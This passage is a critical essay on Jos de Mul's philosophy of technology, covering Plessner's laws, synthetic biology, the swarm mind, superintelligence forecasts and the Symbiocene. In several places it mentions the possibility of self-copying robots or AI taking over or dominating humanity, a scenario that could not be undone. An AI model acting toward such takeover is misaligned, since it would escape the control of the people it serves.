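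De Mul had already used Plessner's first law, that humans are "artificial by nature", to answer the complaint that enhancement is unnatural. He now adds that this relation is reversing, and that future life will increasingly be *natural by artifice*. He is thinking of synthetic biology, in which biologists transplant whole genomes, assemble organisms from standard genetic parts and add new letters to the four-letter alphabet of DNA. The resulting organisms grow and reproduce as natural ones do, but their make-up began as a design. Natural selection drove evolution for billions of years, and breeders have long supplemented it. De Mul expects an "unnatural selection of artificial elements" to increasingly replace natural selection.

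This partly restores the conservative's case, which the original law had weakened. De Mul answers the charge of unnaturalness by appealing to continuity, but against Plessner he argues for a break, because something new is coming that the old stages don't cover. Both can be true, since gradual change may end in a difference of kind. But then the long history of harmless tools offers little reassurance. De Mul's argument therefore partly supports a conservative who objects that the change is unprecedented rather than unnatural.

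The second law, mediated immediacy, becomes *immediate mediality*. De Mul thinks technology is taking over the mediating role that the body has in Plessner's version. An astronomer who puts down a telescope still sees the sky, but the experience of telepresence would not exist without the equipment, and the better the equipment works, the less its user notices it. In Verbeek's example, a cochlear implant connects directly to the auditory nerve, and he describes the deaf person's new hearing as a joint activity of human and device. Human experience has always been mediated, so there is no natural, unmediated experience for conservatives to protect.

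This law is a bigger problem for the transhumanist, because it also concerns control. The independence that Plessner attributed to artefacts was largely metaphorical for hammers and houses. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who attributes agency to laboratory instruments and safety belts, admits that he overstates the case. De Mul argues that synthetic biology and artificial life make the metaphor literal, because they produce agents whose behaviour is hard to predict and harder to control. People may come to merge such agents with their own bodies. Traditional precaution suits risks that can be listed and estimated. De Mul thinks we have to rethink what precaution means here, because the makers may not know what could go wrong, or may disagree about what would count as going wrong.

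However, de Mul treats very different things alike. A microbe that multiplies and mutates outside the laboratory is an agent acting on its own, but a brain stimulator that delivers a fixed current is not. The trouble the stimulator caused the Parkinson's patient came from how his brain responded. Both cases still count against anyone who promises full control.

De Mul's third revision, the one transhumanists will like least, replaces Plessner's utopian standpoint with a *tragic standpoint*. De Mul warns that new technologies may deepen the homelessness that Plessner thought no eccentric being could escape. A person who already stands outside one body is unlikely to feel more at home by standing outside two. He writes that if we overcome anything, "it will not be our alienation, but rather our specific form of life".

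De Mul offers no evidence about how happy enhanced people are, which limits his argument. The implant did not give the Parkinson's patient peace with himself, but it did get him out of bed, and he thought that was worth living in a hospital for. Less pain and a longer life are good even for beings who, in Plessner's sense, are never at home in the world. The third law undermines only the promise of final contentment. To deliver that, an engineer would have to remove the distance from which people find fault with their lives. People who lost that distance would be content in the way an animal is, and would have moved down Plessner's stages.

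### Tragic humanism and the successors of humanity

De Mul calls the resulting outlook *tragic humanism*. He takes his sense of "tragic" partly from the philosopher Marjorie Grene's reading of Plessner. Grene writes that living things, unlike lifeless ones, have a destiny, because they develop and must die. Humans also know their destiny and have to do something with it, so necessity and freedom coincide in their lives, as do accident and meaning. De Mul uses the ancient word "tragic" for this coincidence.

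De Mul then extends this idea from individuals to the species. Every species eventually dies out. He suggests that humans may be destined to become the first species to create its own evolutionary successors, both freely and because their nature compels them. He finds this prospect both grand and dreadful. Reaching a stage beyond the eccentric one may also require humans to give way to these successors.

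The word "compels" can mislead, because Plessner's first law establishes only that humans must make things, not which things they must make. A people could satisfy it completely with houses, music and medicine. De Mul needs necessity for his humanism to be tragic, and freedom for anyone to be responsible. But he can show only a general need to make things. Building a successor would be a decision made by particular people, who could not excuse it by appealing to human nature. A more modest version of his view holds up better: someone will probably try to build a successor, and the results will be hard to foresee, so we should think now about what we would be making.

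De Mul also considers whether we could understand such beings. He proposes a "hermeneutics of artificial life", a study of how artificial things interpret their surroundings. He ranked the computers of his day lowest, because they only manipulated symbols. Above them he placed more complex robots, which interpret their environment to act in it, and then humans, who grasp meaning. Beyond human understanding, there may be kinds of interpretation that no human intelligence can follow. De Mul is still fairly hopeful. He sees organic and artificial life as one continuous chain, and because we help make the next links, we may understand them up to a point.

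Even if we understood our successors, we would still have to decide whether to welcome them. Ernste (2023), who also works from Plessner, asks in *Critical critical posthumanism in human geography* how those who imagine an artificial species making humans redundant can judge that without a standard of value. He suspects that the standard always turns out to be a human one. De Mul does not call us redundant, but he does speak of a level *beyond* ours, which is easily taken to mean a better one. Plessner's stages rank forms of life by how they relate to themselves. By that measure humans stand above animals, but they are also the only ones who cannot feel at home, so a being one stage further up might be worse off still.

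## Homo sapiens 3.0, the swarm mind and superintelligence

De Mul brought the idea of evolutionary successors to a wider public in his short essay *Kunstmatig van nature*. Its subtitle, *Onderweg naar Homo sapiens 3.0* ("On the way to Homo sapiens 3.0"), numbers the human species like software. Bert Boekschoten reviewed the essay together with Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* in *Sapiens, ken je zelf!* (Gea, 2014). He writes that both writers expect technical supplements, genetic improvement, robots and a "Wikipedia swarm mind" to shape the human future, and that in their view the future belongs to the cyborg.

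Boekschoten finds De Mul's version elegant but not very plausible. De Mul is convinced that people with superior technology are the best adapted to survive, and Boekschoten objects that this ignores guerrilla warfare and demography. The United States lost in Vietnam despite having far better weapons than its opponents. This is only weak evidence against De Mul, because people who defeat a better-equipped enemy can later adopt its technology, as the Vietnamese have done. The demographic objection is stronger, because in biology the best adapted are those who leave the most descendants, and some of the most technically advanced countries, such as South Korea, have the lowest birth rates in the world. De Mul can answer that implants and networks spread by adoption, not by birth, but then he is using "best adapted" only as a metaphor and can't cite evolutionary theory to support it.

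In *Posthumanism*, Van der Heijden quotes the essay's suggestion that humans may create their own successors, and concludes that "we get to decide for ourselves who we will become". De Mul claims less, since he calls such a future a possible destiny in the essay and has said that we may be unable to stop the swarm mind.

### The swarm mind

In De Mul's swarm mind (*zwermgeest*) scenario, linked human minds and computers form one shared mind. He discussed it in a 2014 talk in Leuven, *De zwermgeest. Een filosofische reflectie op neurotechnologie*, and in a 2018 essay for the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, *Zwermgeesterij. Een posthumaan scenario*. In an older sense, the Dutch word means a religious fanatic.

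*Encyclopedias, hive minds and global brains*, a 2017 article by De Mul, explains how such a mind might come about. De Mul starts from the stages into which the neuropsychologist Merlin Donald divided the evolution of human thinking. The apes from which we descend lived in the present. Homo erectus could also imitate animals and companions on purpose, and Homo sapiens could speak. Later, people began to store knowledge outside their heads, in pictures and above all in writing. Each step let them share more of what they had in mind, and De Mul calls even the groups that formed through imitation a "hive mind light".

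He adds computers as a further stage. Someone who writes down a sum stores the result on paper but still does the adding, whereas a spreadsheet does the adding too. People now outsource part of their thinking as well as their memory. They have also moved closer to their machines, from a few mainframes per country to phones that nearly everyone carries. In an interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam from about 2018, De Mul considers an implanted chip only a small step further and mentions that Facebook was working on a brain interface.

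De Mul compares the possible result to a colony of bees or termites, and he thinks we can already see it forming when an online bookshop suggests titles that other buyers chose. Amazon had patented "anticipatory shipping", which predicts where a book will sell and sends it there before anyone orders it. He told Annemiek Schrijver in *Jezelf realiseren; een niet te voltooien proces* (2019) that such a collective mind is in some respects richer and more all-knowing than individuals.

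These steps are real, but they lead to a group that knows more than its members, which is different from a group that has experiences of its own. A woman who buys a novel because other readers bought it makes use of what thousands of strangers did, but she doesn't feel what they felt while reading it. DeDeo (2014), in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia*, points out that group-level cognitive states are common in human social systems. Markets and parliaments have long had them, and the people who take part remain human. Similarly, a swarm of bees can choose a nest site although no single bee has compared all the candidates, but each bee keeps its own nervous system, and nobody has shown that the colony feels anything.

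Direct links between brains would be better evidence. Poortier, Myin and Verbeek (2022), in *Wat maakt de mens?*, describe the ambition of Elon Musk's company Neuralink to let people communicate from brain to brain, so that a group of scientists might form one large brain. Researchers tried a simple version in 2019 with a game like Tetris. Two players could see whether a falling block needed turning, but the third, who controlled the block, could not. Electrodes on the scalp detected each sender's decision, and a magnetic pulse to the third player's head conveyed it by either making her see a flash of light or not. The three played successfully without speaking. But the third player received only a yes or a no from each of the others and still had to work out what to do with it, so the link was much closer to a telegraph than to a shared mind.

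De Mul names a biological obstacle to humans becoming a superorganism. Bert Hölldobler and E.O. Wilson, who studied insect societies, argue that insects tend to form colonies when they store food from several sources, which humans also do. But the members of a colony are also close relatives, and humans in general are not. The biologist Joan Strassmann therefore thinks there is "far too much conflict" among humans for them to become a superorganism. Wikipedia illustrates both human cooperation and conflict. When De Mul wrote, its volunteers had produced more than 40 million articles in over 290 languages, and they fought "edit wars" over the controversial ones.

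Natural selection can favour self-sacrifice when the beneficiaries carry the same genes. A company or a state that links people together does not have to wait for natural selection, so people's low relatedness suggests that a swarm would be quarrelsome, not that it could not form. Making people more alike could end the quarrels. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, fears that Wikipedia is doing this. He calls it "digital Maoism", in which the loudest majority wins and its view appears as the truth, with no visible author. De Mul adds that this majority is mostly young, white, male and English-speaking. He cites a finding that only 2.6% of the articles tied to a place were about Africa, where 14% of the world's people lived.

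De Mul still hopes for an encyclopedia in which users follow many paths through a subject and think other people's thoughts as well as their own. The swarm mind he would welcome is therefore the least likely to become a single mind, because it depends on preserving the differences that Strassmann regards as the obstacle.

### Robots and superintelligence

De Mul thought robots would remain less intelligent than humans for a long time. In the university's interview, he granted that people have reason to fear autonomous robots, and even that robots able to copy themselves could take over. If superintelligence did develop, he thought it would combine human and artificial intelligence.

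The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that artificial intelligence might dominate or even eliminate us. De Mul told Schrijver that he sees an old Christian pattern in this warning, in which the creature turns against whoever plays God, as in *Frankenstein*. In Japan, where the taboo on playing God hardly exists, people regard robots as helpers and hold funerals for broken robot dogs. This may explain why Hawking's warning appeals to Western audiences. But a fear with a religious history can still be correct, so we have to judge it by what machines can do.

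In the university's interview, De Mul did offer evidence of that kind. He said that computers could beat us at chess, but robots had trouble climbing stairs and recognising faces, and researchers had not yet simulated the complete nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with very few neurons. The examples of stairs and faces soon became outdated. People have unlocked their phones with face recognition since 2017, and companies have been able to buy four-legged robots that climb stairs since 2020.

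De Mul's example of the roundworm has held up better, and it is still sobering for anyone who hopes to upload a mind. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Yet a detailed model from 2024, which steers a simulated worm's body towards food, includes only 136 of them. In the same year, researchers published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts for sugar, but it treats all neurons as the same simple unit and leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

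But it was a poor guide to machine intelligence, because the developers of today's leading AI systems did not try to copy a nervous system neuron by neuron. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company Anthropic, and its AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge, who said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". De Mul was speaking of robots, and a proof does not show what a machine can do with a body. But his forecast was about intellect, and in mathematics it proved wrong within about eight years.

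His other forecast, that superintelligence would come from a combination of humans and AI, did better. A human and an AI produced the proof together, although this required no connection to Alpöge's brain. Claude had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which De Mul describes to Schrijver as a kind of iCloud of human memory. But if learning from human texts is enough to make a system a "combination", almost any AI would count and the forecast would rule out almost nothing. It is worth testing only if it means that living people must keep contributing.

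On that reading, the trend is against him. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. People were still needed for more than half of these tasks, so the combination exists, but the human share is shrinking.

The same figures lend some support to another of De Mul's worries. He told Schrijver that he was less afraid of superior AI than of being ruled by *inferior* AI, since we already have to adapt constantly to the limitations of our technology, such as the "mindless uniformity" of Facebook pages. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to serve models to users. A manager impressed by the first result might give the agents the second job too. De Mul presents his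 fear as an alternative to Hawking's, but both can be justified, because a system can be far better than we are at some tasks and worse at others.

### Consciousness and the body

The university's interview also includes the claim that experiments in which robots share sensor data with humans have proven that human consciousness "is not attached to its biological body", so a mind could be anywhere. This is hard to reconcile with De Mul's earlier work, since in 2003 he insisted, against Moravec, that even experience in cyberspace is bodily. The claim is not a direct quote from De Mul, so the wording may be the interviewer's, but it resembles his account of telepresence too closely to dismiss as a slip.

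The two positions are compatible if "not attached" refers to where a person's experience is centred. The woman in the van sees the cellar from the robot's position, but with her own eyes and brain. If "not attached" means that her consciousness could continue without her body, the experiments don't support the claim, because none of them tested consciousness without a body.

The interview then turns to whether consciousness, "once detached from its physical manifestation", could become post-individual, as in bees and termites. But bees and termites have bodies, and members of a human swarm mind could too, so De Mul can keep the scenario without claiming that consciousness can be detached from the body. He would only have to stop presenting telepresence as a step towards a swarm mind, since seeing from a second location doesn't connect one person's mind to another's.

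### What De Mul wants done

De Mul argues that environmental problems have become so complex that people must combine their intelligence in a network to deal with them, so he does not oppose the swarm mind itself. This is a good argument for sharing knowledge, as climate scientists do when they pool their measurements, but not for merging minds. He objects to companies such as Google and Facebook using the network to make money and sell people things they don't need. He recommends Lanier's proposal that Google pay users for their likes, so that the system promotes equality instead of making the rich richer.

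Paying users would spread the money more evenly, but it would give them no say in what a company does with their likes, and it would give them a new reason to hand over more. If the danger is that a few firms steer a collective mind, the remedy has to change who steers it.

De Mul has since given his own discipline a role in such questions, as the title of his chapter *The Political Task of Philosophical Anthropology in the Age of Converging Technologies* (2021) indicates. There is a good case for this, because a parliament debating brain implants has to rely on some idea of what a human being is, even if no one states it. He has also continued to work on prediction. His publication list at Erasmus University Rotterdam includes a 2023 chapter, written with three colleagues, on how predictive algorithms affect how we understand ourselves.

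De Mul gives his broadest answer in *Welkom in het Symbioceen*, which treats the growing integration of human and artificial intelligence as a global problem alongside the climate crisis and the struggle between democracy and authoritarian rule. He defines symbiosis as humans, other organisms and lifeless things living together. It can link members of one species, members of different species, or organisms and technical artefacts. He distinguishes six kinds of relation, from cooperation that benefits both partners to hostility that kills one of them.

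Glenn Albrecht, who has written about the Symbiocene since 2011, commented below Erasmus Magazine's favourable column on the book. He welcomed De Mul to the subject and thanked him for expanding a "positive vision of the future". He did not mention that De Mul's view is very different. De Mul does not see the Symbiocene as a happier age to come, since symbiosis has both created and destroyed life for almost four billion years.

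The first criticism appeared in the newspaper Trouw under the headline *De Mul rekt het begrip symbiose wel heel ver op* ("De Mul stretches the concept of symbiosis very far"; Riemersma, 2024). Many biologists already count parasites as symbionts, so including hostile relations stretches the concept only a little. Including artefacts stretches it further and causes a problem in the case of AI. A tapeworm benefits from its host, but when a recommendation algorithm predicts a reader's choices, the company that owns the algorithm benefits, not the algorithm itself. Describing the reader and the algorithm as the two partners therefore leaves out the company, the party De Mul complained about in the interview.

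De Mul acknowledges that the book offers no simple solutions. He wants a "political ecology" in which people celebrate the richness of symbiotic life and accept that life is also destructive, and he wants to get beyond both naive hope and unjustified despair. Since nobody can foresee every risk, he thinks we can only go on in "careful recklessness". This is sensible advice for steps that people can reverse, such as joining a network they can leave. It is much less useful for robots that copy themselves, because by De Mul's own account they could take over, and people might not be able to undo that.
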